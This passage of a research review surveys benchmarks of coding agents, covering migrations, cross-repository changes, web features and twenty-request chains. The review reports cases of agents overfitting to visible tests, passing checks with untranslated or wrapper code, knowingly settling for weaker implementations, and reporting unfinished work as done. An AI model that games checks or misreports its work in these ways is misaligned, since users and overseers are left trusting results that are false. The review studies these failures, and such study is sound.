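High scores on the examples were also a poor guide to performance on unseen cases. Eleven creation runs ended with at least 90 points on the examples, but the resulting agents averaged 9.9 on unseen cases. The unseen cases deliberately cover more of the requirements, so the gap may reflect parts missing from the agents as well as how closely the models fitted their work to the examples.

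The five improvement tasks allow a fairer comparison because their visible and unseen cases come from the same pool. On these tasks, the selected versions gained an average of 13.1 points on visible cases and 1.8 on unseen ones. Picking the best of several versions on as few as ten cases favours lucky results, which explains some of the difference. But 14 of the 25 runs also produced code tailored to the visible cases.

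The absolute scores are less informative about ordinary software because the delivered product is itself an agent that calls a language model, so its output can vary even when its code is sound. Results also varied widely between builds. In a smaller follow-up, GPT-5.6 Sol added the same tutoring feature three times and scored 33, 33 and 91. No Claude model was tested.

### More examples and an instruction to test

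Wang, Qian and colleagues then varied the number of examples on two creation tasks, with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash building each agent three times. Without examples, its PDF translators averaged 0 and its slide-making agents averaged 4. With two examples, both averages rose to about 34. With four, the translators averaged 33 and the slide makers fell to 15. The extra two examples brought no clear benefit, but three builds per condition are too few to show that they hurt performance.

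Telling the model to test its work made less difference. The added instruction asked it to write at least six more test cases, covering every major function, and to run the new agent on them from start to finish. The translators' average rose from 39 to 49, which is within the normal variation between builds. The slide makers' average went from 30 to 31, although their scores varied less. A different instruction, which prescribed the agent's design, left the translators' average at about 40 and lowered the slide makers' average from 30 to 7.

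The researchers also rebuilt all ten new agents with a time limit two and a half times as long for each case. These agents averaged 70.3 in their last round on the examples and 31.5 on unseen cases. None used up the longer limit, so lack of running time doesn't explain the gap.

### Migrations that never took place

A migration moves a working program to a different technology without changing what it does, for example by rewriting a C library in Rust. Unlike a new feature, it has no fail-to-pass tests, because the original program already behaves correctly. All the behavioural tests are pass-to-pass, so an agent can pass every one by returning the original program unchanged. Adding more tests doesn't help, because their expected answers also come from the original.

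Hong, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *SWE Refactor Bench*, therefore tested separately whether the migration had happened. Their benchmark, published in August, has 20 migrations of open-source projects such as SQLite and zlib, with 6 to 30 hours for each. A language model compared the old and new code against a list of criteria, such as whether the build still compiled any C. It judged each criterion three times, and the majority decided. The researchers also ran about 130,000 behavioural checks across the 20 projects. Eight models at various effort settings made 520 attempts:

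| | Passed every behavioural check | Failed at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Migrated | 88 | 252 |
| Not migrated | 30 | 150 |

An agent can end up in the bottom-left group by copying the C file under a new name, or by writing a thin layer of Rust that forwards every call to the old C code. Only 30 of the 520 attempts were in this group, but all 30 passed every behavioural check, so a user who relied on those checks would have accepted them. They make up a quarter of the 118 attempts that passed every check.

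Five of the 30, however, were actual translations of cmark, a library that processes formatted text, from C into Rust. The agents had rewritten it statement by statement and kept C's manual memory management, so the new code lacked the safety that was the reason for moving to Rust. A user who only wanted to stop using C might have accepted them. The audit was also slightly strict. Two software researchers reviewed 156 of the attempts and disagreed with the audit on 16. They judged 14 of those to be genuine migrations that the audit had rejected, though only two of the 14 had passed every behavioural check.

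Most failed implementations were incomplete or faulty rather than hollow. Some faults were very small omissions. Five models each moved the Python library PyCryptodome to a new build system and passed 380 of 381 checks. All five failed the same check because their package had an empty description, which would have left its page blank in Python's package index.

Six more coding agents then checked the 88 attempts that met both conditions, each with an hour to find a difference from the original program. Only 28 attempts passed, or 5.4% of all attempts, and 13 of the 20 migrations had no accepted solution. Claude Opus 5 did best, with five accepted migrations out of 20 at its most successful setting.

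### Do agents forget what they were asked to do?

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) suggest in *RepoZero* that agents lose track of the original request in long runs, where it can end up far behind their latest work. In this May benchmark, agents had to recreate Python libraries in JavaScript, and C or C++ libraries in Rust. The opening prompt described the functions, gave four test cases with their correct outputs, and set constraints such as a ban on outside packages and on calling the original language. An agent passed a task only if its program's output exactly matched the original's on every test case, including the hidden ones.

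Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, passing 55% of the JavaScript tasks and 48% of the Rust tasks in mini-SWE-agent. Some agents built on open models failed even the four cases in the prompt. The researchers attribute this mainly to "contextual drift", in which an agent loses track of earlier requirements as its run grows longer.

Forgetting is a plausible cause of missing implementations, particularly when a scaffold shortens the history to fit the context window. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) gives the example of an agent fixing a bug. The agent may not fix the bug if the shortened history leaves out the details of a failed test, and it may never apply a fix it had decided on if the history leaves out that decision.

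But the agent may have remembered a failed test case and been unable to write code that passes it. RepoZero didn't compare short and long runs of the same task, or repeat the requirements partway through, either of which would help show whether the agent forgot the case or couldn't solve it.

Other studies offer little evidence that agents steadily forget what they have to do. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) tested models in simulated debugging conversations. As the conversations grew longer, models increasingly broke rules about what to avoid but kept following rules about what to include. At turn 13, Mistral Large 3 gave the required incident number in every reply but broke a ban on bullet points in 63% of them. Including a number is much easier than implementing a feature, so the result may not carry over to coding. In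 *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), which gives agents long chains of coding requests, missed requirements stayed at 13–15% of failures throughout the chain.

Agents seem only slightly worse at following instructions to do something than instructions to avoid something. *Harness-IF* (2026) found that agents broke 24% of instructions that required an action and 21% of those that set a prohibition or an upper limit. Of the 8,440 broken instructions, 77% were cases of doing too little, mainly because most instructions required an action.

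Telling an agent which requirement its program violates doesn't always lead to a fix. In eight of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's ten editing runs on AgentSWE, the delivered program still violated a requirement on unseen cases after the feedback had named it.

### Choosing a weaker version

An agent can also remember a requirement and decide not to meet it in full. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a DeepSWE task on cattrs, a Python library that turns raw data into structured objects. The task required a new method that would use new data to repair the fields of an object that had failed to convert, while preserving the fields that had converted successfully.

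DeepSeek V4 Flash first considered applying the new data only to the failed fields, the correct approach. It then chose to merge all the old and new data instead, which could overwrite good fields. Its reasoning described this as "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". The code passed only 67 of 69 tests, so the task counted as failed.

Wang and Zhang list four reasons agents give for such choices. An agent may reinterpret the requirement, assume that a situation won't arise, settle for a weaker version, or see a conflict with another requirement.

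Asking GPT-5.6-Luna to check its finished work against a list of requirements didn't improve its pass@1 on DeepSWE, which was 44.3% with or without the checklist. This suggests that forgetting requirements isn't the main problem, since the checklist restates every requirement. An agent that has already judged its choice acceptable can approve it again during the check.

Wang and Zhang got better results by asking the agent, just before it wrote any code, where it had decided to depart from the request. The question appeared to come from the task's maintainers, who might revise the description, so the agent could report a departure without admitting a mistake. The researchers then told the agent that the description would not change and asked it to reconsider each choice. Pass@1 rose to 50.2%, averaged over four runs. A single run with the same question but without the maintainers' framing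 scored 43.4%, the same as an ordinary run. The full method eliminated only about a tenth of GPT-5.6-Luna's failures, so most had other causes or involved choices that the agent didn't report or correct.

### Stopping when the agent's own checks pass

An agent may stop once its own checks pass, even if they cover only part of the request. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* found that in 75.3% of failed runs, the agent either skipped a relevant test of what the user would do or tested a helper function or stand-in instead. This figure alone doesn't show that these testing gaps lead to failure, because they might be just as common in successful runs.

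Detailed specifications don't remove the problem. In *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), ten agents built the first version of a feature from a document that listed the acceptance criteria, function names and error messages. They could run their own tests but received no results from the hidden tests, and 37% of these first versions failed the hidden ones.

Better tests can keep an agent working when it would otherwise have stopped. On the JavaScript tasks in RepoZero, a second agent wrote new test cases and ran the original library to get the correct answers. After up to two rounds of testing and repair, DeepSeek V3.1's pass rate rose from 26% to 43% in OpenHands and from 44% to 52% in mini-SWE-agent. A new feature usually has no original program to supply the correct answers.

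*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, May 2026) found that agents can pass every visible test and still leave much of the work undone. Agents built 30 systems, from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests checked each feature separately, while the hidden tests checked the same features in combination, without adding requirements. All the models passed nearly all the visible tests, but stronger models did better on the hidden ones. The gap between visible and hidden scores tended to widen with project size. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation in the gap, and some small projects had large gaps too.

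In one of these projects, an agent had to build a database that answers SQL queries. It wrote separate code to combine tables, group rows and filter the groups, and each piece passed its own tests. But when a query combined a table of employees with a table of departments and then grouped the result by department, it failed because the grouping code couldn't find columns from the second table. The program passed all the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones.

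## Parts that do not fit together

The parts of the SpecBench database worked alone but not together, which is an integration failure. Five parts have ten possible pairs and twelve have 66, so although most pairs never interact, a larger job has many more places where such a failure can occur.

### How connections fail

Suppose the bookshop introduces discount codes. An agent has to store the codes, apply them at checkout and show the discount on the bill.

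The simplest fault occurs when one part of a program uses the wrong name or type when it refers to another. If the discount record has a field called percent and the invoice code reads a field called rate, the C++ program won't build. In *FeatureBench*, the most common error in code by Claude Opus 4.5 was an undefined name, often because the model had edited one file without adding the references that file needed to other files. The model also guessed at the interfaces of components in other files instead of opening those files, which led to many wrong types and missing attributes.

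Two agents working at the same time can cause a naming error even if neither guesses a name. In an example from *CooperBench* (2026), one agent added the function `register_filter` to a Python module while another rewrote a class in the same module. The two versions merged with no reported conflict, but the merged file lacked the new function, so code that imported it failed.

Parts can also use the right names but interpret the data differently. If checkout stores a 10% discount as 10 and the invoice code subtracts 10 euros, the bill is wrong even though both handle a valid number. *The Specification Gap* (2026) tested such mismatches by giving two agents opposite preferences, one for lists and the other for dictionaries (collections that look up values by name). As the researchers removed detail from the specification, the share of cases in which the agents' code worked together fell from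 58.2% to 24.6%. Because the researchers created the conflict deliberately, those rates show how much a precise specification helps but give little indication of how often such conflicts occur in practice.

Shared data causes similar trouble when each part keeps its own copy. If the shop's admin page has a separate list of discount codes, a code the owner deletes there still works at checkout.

Two parts can even agree with each other and both be wrong. In one of Wang and colleagues' WideSWE tasks, services in Sentry, an error-tracking product, pass each other details of Java errors. The task called for a structured record, but GPT-5.6 Sol made both the sender and the receiver use a plain string. The agent's local tests passed, partly because a test it had added also supplied a string, but the receiver passed only one of its six fail-to-pass tests. In another task, the two sides correctly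 followed different rules. The Java version of a networking library had to send only positive time limits, while the Go version had to keep accepting the zeros that older programs send.

Sometimes a component is correct but nothing uses it. *AgentX* (2026) describes agents that improve an industrial recommender system. In its example, an agent that doesn't know how the codebase registers new components may write a scorer, which ranks items, without connecting it to the live service. Such wiring errors made up 7% of failed parts on RoadmapBench. In *An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen* (2026), where teams of agents built systems from scratch, wiring faults in the user interface made up only 2.6% of 1,440 failed checks.

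The remaining kind of mismatch occurs when an agent changes one part of the code but not another part that must change with it. If checkout subtracts the discount but the refund code still pays back the full price, a customer can make money by returning a book. *SWE-Bench Mobile* (2026) reports such incomplete changes in 4–7% of tasks, for example when an agent changes a data model but not the screen that displays it. Some of the benchmark's tests count the files an agent changed, so they could also reject a working solution that divides the code among files differently.

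Agents sometimes leave out a matching change even after identifying where it is needed. In another Sentry task, GPT-5.6 Sol stated that the fault was in the library for Godot, a game engine, where it calls a second library. It then changed only the second library. That library passed all 11 of its fail-to-pass tests, but the Godot library failed its only one.

Related code is harder for an agent to find when no function call leads to it. In *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents*, the agent moved a feature's main steps but missed the rules that checked what users typed into its form. The old program attached those rules to form events, outside the classes the agent concentrated on.

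### CrossSWE: tasks that need more than one repository

In November 2026, Chen and colleagues published CrossSWE, a benchmark of 171 real changes that each span at least two repositories. One involves oauth2-proxy, which handles logins for web services, and Higress, a gateway that directs traffic to them. When a login session was renewed, the software merged several cookies (small pieces of data that a browser stores) into one header, and the login failed. The fix requires oauth2-proxy to keep the cookies as a list and Higress to send each one separately.

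To confirm that a task needs every repository, the researchers ran its fail-to-pass tests on every combination of old and patched repositories. With N repositories there are 2^N combinations, so two repositories give four:

| oauth2-proxy | Higress | Required test result |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | Fail |
| Patched | Old | Fail |
| Old | Patched | Fail |
| Patched | Patched | Pass |

If only oauth2-proxy changes, the two programs no longer agree on how to pass cookies. If only Higress changes, oauth2-proxy still doesn't supply cookies as a list. The researchers kept a task only if its tests passed with all the patches applied and failed when any patch was missing.

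This check rules out tasks that an agent could solve in one repository. It doesn't prove that the changes depend on each other, because a test suite covering two unrelated changes would also fail until both were made. So the researchers also read each candidate's development history to confirm that its changes belonged to the same task.

Of the 171 tasks, 165 involve two repositories, five involve three and one involves five. More than half of the reference solutions change over ten files, and two-thirds change over 200 lines. The agent receives only the repositories each task involves, so it doesn't have to work out which ones matter, as it would in WideSWE, where a workspace can hold up to 20 others.

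Five models attempted the tasks in mini-SWE-agent, with limits of 300 steps and $10 per task.

| Model | Tasks resolved | Average steps | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.5% | 33 | $0.35 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 52.6% | 153 | $0.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.3% | 29 | $0.52 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 45.0% | 182 | $0.29 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 43.9% | 142 | $0.34 |

The number of steps varied about sixfold, but the size of the final changes varied much less. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude made larger edits early in the run, while DeepSeek and GLM alternated between small edits and tests.

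The researchers read failed runs and assigned each one a main cause. Inconsistency between repositories, such as incompatible interfaces or data formats, was the most common cause for all five models. It caused 44.2% of GPT-6.1 Sol's failures, 41.2% of Claude's, 40.7% of GLM's and 29.2% of DeepSeek's. Incomplete implementation caused another 25–29% of failures for Claude, DeepSeek and GLM. DeepSeek's failures were more varied, with 18.8% breaking existing behaviour and 14.6% mishandling unusual inputs.

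The differences between models are uncertain. DeepSeek failed 81 tasks, but its percentages fit a sample of 48 failures, 14 of them inconsistencies. With so few cases, its gap with GPT-6.1 Sol could be due to chance. The inconsistency category is also broad because it includes build failures caused by mismatches between repositories, and the benchmark selects for tasks where these can occur. Inconsistency would probably cause a smaller share of failures in ordinary work inside one repository.

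### How much of the difficulty is coordination?

GPT-6.1 Sol scored 75.2% on DeepSWE, about 17 points more than on CrossSWE, but the two benchmarks' tasks differ in many ways besides the number of repositories. For a closer comparison, Chen and colleagues split the 165 two-repository tasks into 330 tasks in which the agent could still see both repositories but had to change only one.

| Model | Joint tasks resolved | One-sided tasks resolved | Steps, joint | Steps, one-sided |
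|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.5% | 64.6% | 33 | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 52.6% | 61.8% | 153 | 127 |

When the agents had only one repository to change, scores rose by only 6 points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 9 for DeepSeek. GPT-6.1 Sol's failure rate fell from 41.5% on the joint tasks to 35.5% on the one-sided ones, so about 85% of it remained. For DeepSeek, 81% remained. Most of the difficulty therefore seems to lie in getting each repository's changes right, and coordinating them adds to it.

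Even the 6 to 9 points can't all be attributed to coordination. An agent has to succeed on both sides of a joint task, so it would usually score lower even if the two changes were unrelated. If success on each side were independent, GPT-6.1 Sol would resolve about 42% of joint tasks (its one-sided rate squared, 0.646²). It resolved 58%, which suggests that the two sides of a task tend to be easy or hard together, or that working on one side helps with the other.

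The comparison covers only two models, and the joint scores include the six tasks with three or more repositories. If the two sets of tasks were independent samples, GPT-6.1 Sol's 6-point gain would be about 1.3 standard errors, so it could be due to chance.

Wang and colleagues instead compared two ways of running GPT-5.6 Sol on the same 89 WideSWE tasks. The agent attempted each task once in a single run with access to all the repositories, and once with a separate run for each repository that had to change, in which it could see only that repository. The single runs resolved 36 tasks and the separate runs 32, although the separate runs used about three times as many requests to the model. The separate runs resolved more bug fixes (13 compared with 10) but fewer features (19 compared with 26). None of these differences in tasks resolved is large enough to rule out chance.

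In the single runs, the agent left 20 of the failed repositories untouched and edited another 53 without success. Separate runs succeeded on 12 of the untouched repositories but only five of the edited ones. Splitting a job can therefore recover work that an agent would otherwise skip, but it seldom corrects code that the agent gets wrong.

Working on each repository in a separate run can also hide information the agent needs. In one task, a program had to read records from another program's database. With both repositories available, the agent looked up the correct table and its `started_at` column. In the separate run, it used a different table and a `started` column, which didn't match the other program. In another task, two repositories had to implement the same behaviour. In the single run, the agent compared them and corrected a difference, but in the separate runs it left errors in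 both.

### New features on web applications

A new feature often has to work with code that the same agent wrote several requests earlier. *EvoWeb* (Nukrai, Alon and colleagues, October 2026) had agents build 32 web applications through ten successive requests each, with no test results between requests. For example, if a user with a page of links asked to pin favourites to the top of each group, a preview built three requests earlier would also have to show the new order.

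After each request from the second onwards, a browser agent ran five tests. Three covered the new feature, one checked it together with an earlier feature, and one repeated a test from an earlier request. The main score, called Grade, reflects the fact that users may give up after a poor result. If a_r is the average test score for request r, from 0 to 1, and m_r is the lowest score up to and including that request, then over ten requests

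Grade = (a₁ + a₂m₁ + a₃m₂ + … + a₁₀m₉) / 10

An application that scores 0.5 on its first request and 1 on all the others gets a Grade of 0.50. If the 0.5 comes on the last request instead, the Grade is 0.95.

Claude Fable 5 had the highest Grade of 14 models, at 0.694, followed by Kimi K3 at 0.684, a difference too small to rank them. For eight of the models, the researchers also calculated a Grade for each type of test:

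| Model | Earlier feature | New feature | New and earlier together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Average of eight models | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

All eight models did worst on the tests that combined features. The gap is modest, and as in CrossSWE, part of it exists because such a test needs two things to work. But the automatic grader may have understated the gap. When people rechecked 100 tests of each kind, their scores averaged 0.775 for new features and 0.720 for combinations, while the grader's averaged 0.770 for both.

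Among the last three requests, every model's accuracy also tended to fall as a request relied on more earlier features or came at the end of a longer chain of them. The more dependent requests may also have been harder in themselves, which could explain some or all of the drop.

Nukrai and colleagues also sorted the failed tests of four Claude models by cause. Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the four, failed 33% of all tests, and in 31% of those failures a record, page or control was missing. Often each page kept its own copy of the data, so an item added by one request never appeared on pages built later. Fable 5 failed only 8% of tests, and a larger share of its failures were wrong values or styling. Qwen3.5 35B, the weakest of the 14 models, left a build error after 2.5% of requests but a runtime error after 36.6%.

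### Keeping the rest of a website working

*PRODUCTWEBBENCH* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) tests whether agents can change an existing website without damaging it. In 320 tasks, a simulated user reveals the requirements in stages, and once an agent passes a stage, that stage's checks stay active for the rest of the run. In another 80 tasks, the agent builds a new site. Thirteen models made 6,979 attempts at changing existing sites, and only 674 attempts passed every check of the requested work. Of those, 190 (28.2%) failed a check on the rest of the site, such as those for blank pages, sideways scrolling or browser errors.

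The 28.2% overstates the damage because some sites already had these faults. Where they could, the researchers ran the same checks on the original sites as a baseline. In 155 of the 190 runs, the agent had broken nothing from an earlier stage. Of those 155, 126 had a baseline, which showed that the fault was there from the start in 76 and that the agent had introduced it in 50. Of all 586 completed runs with a baseline, 18.3% broke something that had previously worked, and 13.3% both did so and ended with a site that still failed a check. When agents damaged the original site, the fault was always sideways scrolling, a browser error or both, so some of these regressions may have been minor for users.

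Some requested features also appeared on the page but did not work. Of the 1,322 runs in which the page contained the required elements, 29.5% failed when the checker used those elements. One task asked for a project filter that would change a label from "Showing 5 of 5" to "Showing 2 of 5" and update the content. A button that only changed colour when clicked would look right in a screenshot but fail this check.

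Wu and colleagues then changed one condition at a time and measured the share of 19 checks that each run passed. Telling the agent not to break unrelated behaviour and to leave everything else exactly as it was raised the share by 7.8 percentage points. Cutting the agent's history to its last five turns lowered the share by 9.4 points, although the agent completed nearly as many stages. Screenshots made no measurable difference across 3,558 pairs of runs, and neither did the edit format or how the simulated user phrased its feedback.

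The scaffold mattered about as much as the model. In a separate test that gave agents the whole task at once, any two of seven scaffolds running Claude Sonnet 4.6 differed by an average of 5.7 points. Switching between Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 in the same scaffold changed the score by 5.1 points. The scaffolds did not all have the same time or token budget, which may explain some of the gap between them.

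The instruction to leave everything else alone is easy to add, but the experiment doesn't show that it prevents regressions. The number of runs that broke something from an earlier stage fell from 12 to 7 out of 99, which could easily be due to chance.

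## Building on earlier mistakes over many requests

Suppose the bookshop's owner asks an agent to add support for foreign currencies, then discount codes, then a monthly sales report, and opens a new conversation each time. On the first request, the agent handles dollar orders correctly but still refunds them in euros. It reports the work as done, and no test covers refunds. On the third request, it has no record of the first conversation. It finds a refund function that looks finished and uses it for the report, so the monthly totals are wrong too.

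A benchmark task normally starts from code that human developers wrote and tested, so the agent doesn't encounter its own earlier mistakes. When an agent handles a series of requests on the same code, it has to build on those mistakes, and each new feature also adds behaviour that a later change can break.

### Chains of twenty requests

Alejandro Cuadron and Arpit Gupta of Amazon measured how coding agents build on earlier mistakes in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, published in November 2026. On their benchmark, BOBA-Bench, ten models each worked through 280 chains of 20 requests, drawn from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. To build the chains, they combined consecutive commits (saved changes) until each group changed both code and tests, and kept only groups with tests that fail before the change and pass after it. Each chain consists of 20 such groups in a row.

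A language model, usually a version of Claude Opus, wrote the specification for each request from the new tests, the commit messages and any linked discussion, without seeing the developers' code. Models from three companies then compared each specification with the hidden tests, and it stayed in the benchmark only if all three accepted the same wording.

The requests are small. The median reference patch changes 73 lines in three files, and a median chain adds about 2,200 lines and touches 25 files. A whole chain is somewhat smaller than a typical RoadmapBench upgrade, but the agent gets it as 20 separate requests and isn't told that more are coming.

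Each request starts a new conversation in mini-SWE-agent. The agent sees the new specification and the code left from the previous request. When it submits, the hidden tests for that request and all earlier ones run in a separate container. The agent does not see the result, and the next request follows whether or not the work was correct.

Cuadron and Gupta count a chain as complete if the final code passes every test that still applies. A stricter measure also requires that the code for each request passed that request's tests when the agent submitted it, and that no passing test ever broke. The table shows both measures, averaged over eight attempts per chain.

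| Model | Complete at the end | Complete with no failure on the way | Broke a working test | Completed in at least one of eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 55.8% | 22.9% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.6% | 50.5% | 28.1% | 82.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2% | 38.7% | 35.1% | 63.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 51.5% | 38.2% | 40.5% | 72.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.2% | 39.8% | 30.1% | 76.1% |
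| GLM-5.3-Flash | 51.1% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 77.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.3% | 37.6% | 37.8% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.2% | 33.3% | 42.2% | 60.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 33.7% | 42.8% | 68.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.2% | 27.5% | 42.4% | 60.0% |

On average, agents completed 51% of chains, and completed just under 40% without any failure along the way. The seven models between Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 scored too closely to rank reliably, but they differ in consistency. GPT-6 Astra and GLM-5.3-Flash completed nearly the same share of chains per attempt, but over eight attempts GLM-5.3-Flash completed many more chains at least once, because GPT-6 Astra more often failed on the same chains.

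Four of the models repeated 58 of the chains in three other scaffolds (Codex, OpenHands and pi), and none completed more chains in any of them than in mini-SWE-agent. GLM-5.3-Flash's completion rate was 29 percentage points lower in Codex than in mini-SWE-agent.

### How small failure rates add up

Cuadron and Gupta report that agents complete the next request about 95% of the time if all the earlier work is correct. Within the chains, however, the models completed only 66–84% of requests. While a chain is still free of failures, each new request has a 3–6% chance of causing the first failure, depending on the model.

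The 95% and 3–6% figures describe nearly the same thing, a single request on working code. The 66–84% figure is lower mainly because the grader counts a request as incomplete if a test that failed after an earlier request is still failing. One unrepaired mistake in the first request can therefore make the other nineteen count as incomplete. Of 55,545 graded requests, 73.0% left every test passing, 8.6% caused a new failure, and 18.3% caused no new failure but left an old one in place.

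These small risks compound, as they do across the parts of one large task. If each request succeeds independently with probability p, all 20 succeed with probability p²⁰. At p = 0.95 this is 36%, close to the strict average of just under 40%. At 0.97 it is 54%, and at 0.94 it is 29%, which is roughly the range between Opus 5.5 and Opus 4.8. Lowering the failure rate per request from 6% to 3% therefore nearly doubles the share of chains with no failure.

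When Cuadron and Gupta calculated p separately for each model, the formula came within three points of every model's actual result. They estimated p from the same chains, so a close match is partly expected, but it does show that the failure rate stays fairly level from the first request to the twentieth. Difficulty may even increase along the chain. Hard chains fail early and drop out of the calculation, which should lower the failure rate among the remaining chains, yet for every model the rate was at least as high in the last five requests as in the first five.

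The strict measure depends only on the first failure, so later failures can't lower it further. Twenty unrelated requests with a 95% success rate would give the same 36%. Most of the drop from 95% of single requests to about half of the chains therefore comes from multiplying success rates, and would occur even if mistakes never harmed later work. Cuadron and Gupta attribute the drop to mistakes the agents don't notice. That is fair in the sense that an agent could have repaired a mistake it noticed. A single outside message that a request had failed, with one chance to repair it, raised average completion from 51% to 59%.

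Without such a message, agents seldom repair earlier mistakes. Of the 12,401 tests that failed at some point in the first attempts, 27% later passed again, usually within one or two requests. Of 1,697 chains that broke, 360 were fully working at the end. These repaired chains account for the gap between the two completion columns in the table.

Models also tend to fail on the same requests. On the first attempt, all ten models failed the same 44 chains and all ten completed another 46. If their failures were independent, fewer than one chain of each kind would be expected. When two models failed in the same chain, they first failed at the same request 45% of the time, compared with about 5% by chance. Replacing one model with another of similar strength would therefore leave many of the same requests undone.

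### Who wrote the code and whether it works

An agent in a chain of requests may struggle because its own earlier code is badly organised or because that code contains mistakes. To separate these causes, Cuadron and Gupta had each model redo the early requests until its code passed all their hidden tests. They then compared how often the model completed the next request starting from this code and starting from the developers' code at the same point in the project.

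Across eleven models, the success rate was on average only one percentage point lower on the agents' code. Three of them, Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, showed a clear gap of about 3 to 4 points. The gap didn't grow steadily between the fourth request and the fourteenth, although the estimates for the fourteenth are rough.

The comparison favors agents in one respect, because it counts only work that eventually passed and so excludes code too tangled for the model to ever get the next request to pass. Most success rates were also above 90% on both kinds of code, so a difference would be hard to detect. Still, the comparison is good evidence that over a dozen or so small requests, agents can extend correct agent-written code nearly as easily as human-written code.

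Cuadron and Gupta tested how five models build on incorrect code. When a model wrongly reported a request as done, they issued the next request anyway. They counted only failures of the new request's own tests, so the old mistake couldn't count twice. The failure rate was on average 18 percentage points higher than for requests that followed a correct one.

A model that gets one request wrong may fail the next because that part of the project is difficult, rather than because of the earlier mistake. As a check, three of the models tried the same requests on the developers' code, which didn't contain the mistake.

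| Model | Failure rate after a correct request | After a silent miss | Same requests as after the miss, on the developers' code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.8% | 21.8% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.3% | 28.5% | 13.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 9.6% | 25.0% | 5.6% |

Harder requests explain about half of the increase for Fable 5, more than a third for GPT-6 Astra, and none for Kimi K3. The rest, 9 to 19 points depending on the model, comes from working on the faulty code, though for Fable 5 it could be due to chance.

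Even among requests that didn't touch the faulty code, the failure rate was 14 to 26 points higher than on the developers' code. For Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, this gap was larger than the average over all requests. This fits the explanation poorly, because faulty code should do the most harm when the next request touches it. The estimates are very imprecise, so this may be noise. It may also mean that a silent miss comes with other weaknesses in the agent's code that the tests for that request don't detect.

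In the ordinary chains, success fell as unrepaired mistakes accumulated. Averaged over the ten models, agents completed about 93% of requests that built on no failed request, 88% of those that built on one, 82% of those that built on two and 74% of those that built on three or more. Part of this decline must come from difficulty, since the chains with many failures are the hard ones.

### Why requests fail

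The first attempts produced 4,787 new failures. GPT-5.6 Sol read the specification, the agent's changes and the test output for each one and assigned a cause. It suspected the tests or found no cause in 1,733 cases, so Claude Fable 5.1 ran those again on the agent's code. Combining the two rounds gives these totals, some of them approximate:

| Cause | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The change broke existing behaviour | 1,486 | 31% |
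| Part of the request was missing | 845 | 18% |
| The new code gave a wrong result | about 660 | 14% |
| The new code was correct but not connected to the path the tests used | about 510 | 11% |
| Other mistakes by the agent | about 290 | 6% |
| The test was stricter than the specification or conflicted with it | 795 | 17% |
| No cause assigned | 195 | 4% |

These labels are rough. On an earlier set of 275 failures, the two kinds of judge model gave the same label only 55% of the time, and no person has checked the new labels. The large share of regressions is more certain because it comes from the test records, not a judge model. Among first failures, 44% broke something that had worked, compared with 21% of later failures. Most of the later failures did not meet the new request.

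When agents broke existing behaviour, it was usually their own earlier work. Of 1,251 regressions in which an existing test failed, 1,111 broke a test from an earlier request in the same chain. In 38.5% of first failures, the new feature passed all its tests and only older behaviour broke, so anyone who tried only the new feature would have accepted the change.

One chain comes from cleo, a Python library for building command-line programs. Request 8 asked for three decorators (labels placed above a function), each of which had to register the function as a command when used alone. GPT-5.6 Sol did this correctly. Request 9 asked for a way to combine all three on one function. Working in a new conversation, the agent searched the project's history for older behaviour to preserve. It saw that the decorators were "only just added in the latest commit", which was its own, and concluded that nobody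 could be relying on them yet. It redesigned them so that two of the three no longer registered anything when used alone. The new test passed, but two tests from request 8 failed and were still failing at the end of the chain.

In lkml, a library for reading and writing a data-modelling language, Claude Fable 5 reversed an earlier change because its tests were out of date. Request 2 had changed an output format, and the developers had updated two of the project's tests to match. But the benchmark hides updated tests, so the agent still had the old versions. Two requests later, Fable 5 saw them fail, mistook the failure for an old bug, and restored the old format, which broke requests 2 and 3. In a real project, the agent would have had the updated tests, so some of the regressions on BOBA-Bench come from the benchmark's setup.

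When Cuadron and Gupta left the tests of completed requests in the code for the agent to read, Fable 5's and GPT-5.6 Sol's success rates on the next request rose by 4 to 5 percentage points. The two models had been failing only about 5–7% of these requests, so this removed most of the failures. The visible tests also revealed names and conventions that the next request relied on, which probably accounts for part of the gain. The improvement was about the same on human-written code as on the agents' own.

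Cuadron and Gupta also attribute failures to agents trusting their own tests, a cause that overlaps with the others. Agents ran tests before 97% of submissions, but a passing run was a poor indicator of whether the request was done. Submissions made after a passing run failed the hidden tests for their own request 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions, and 59% of all such failures followed a passing run.

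### Small projects and requests written by a model

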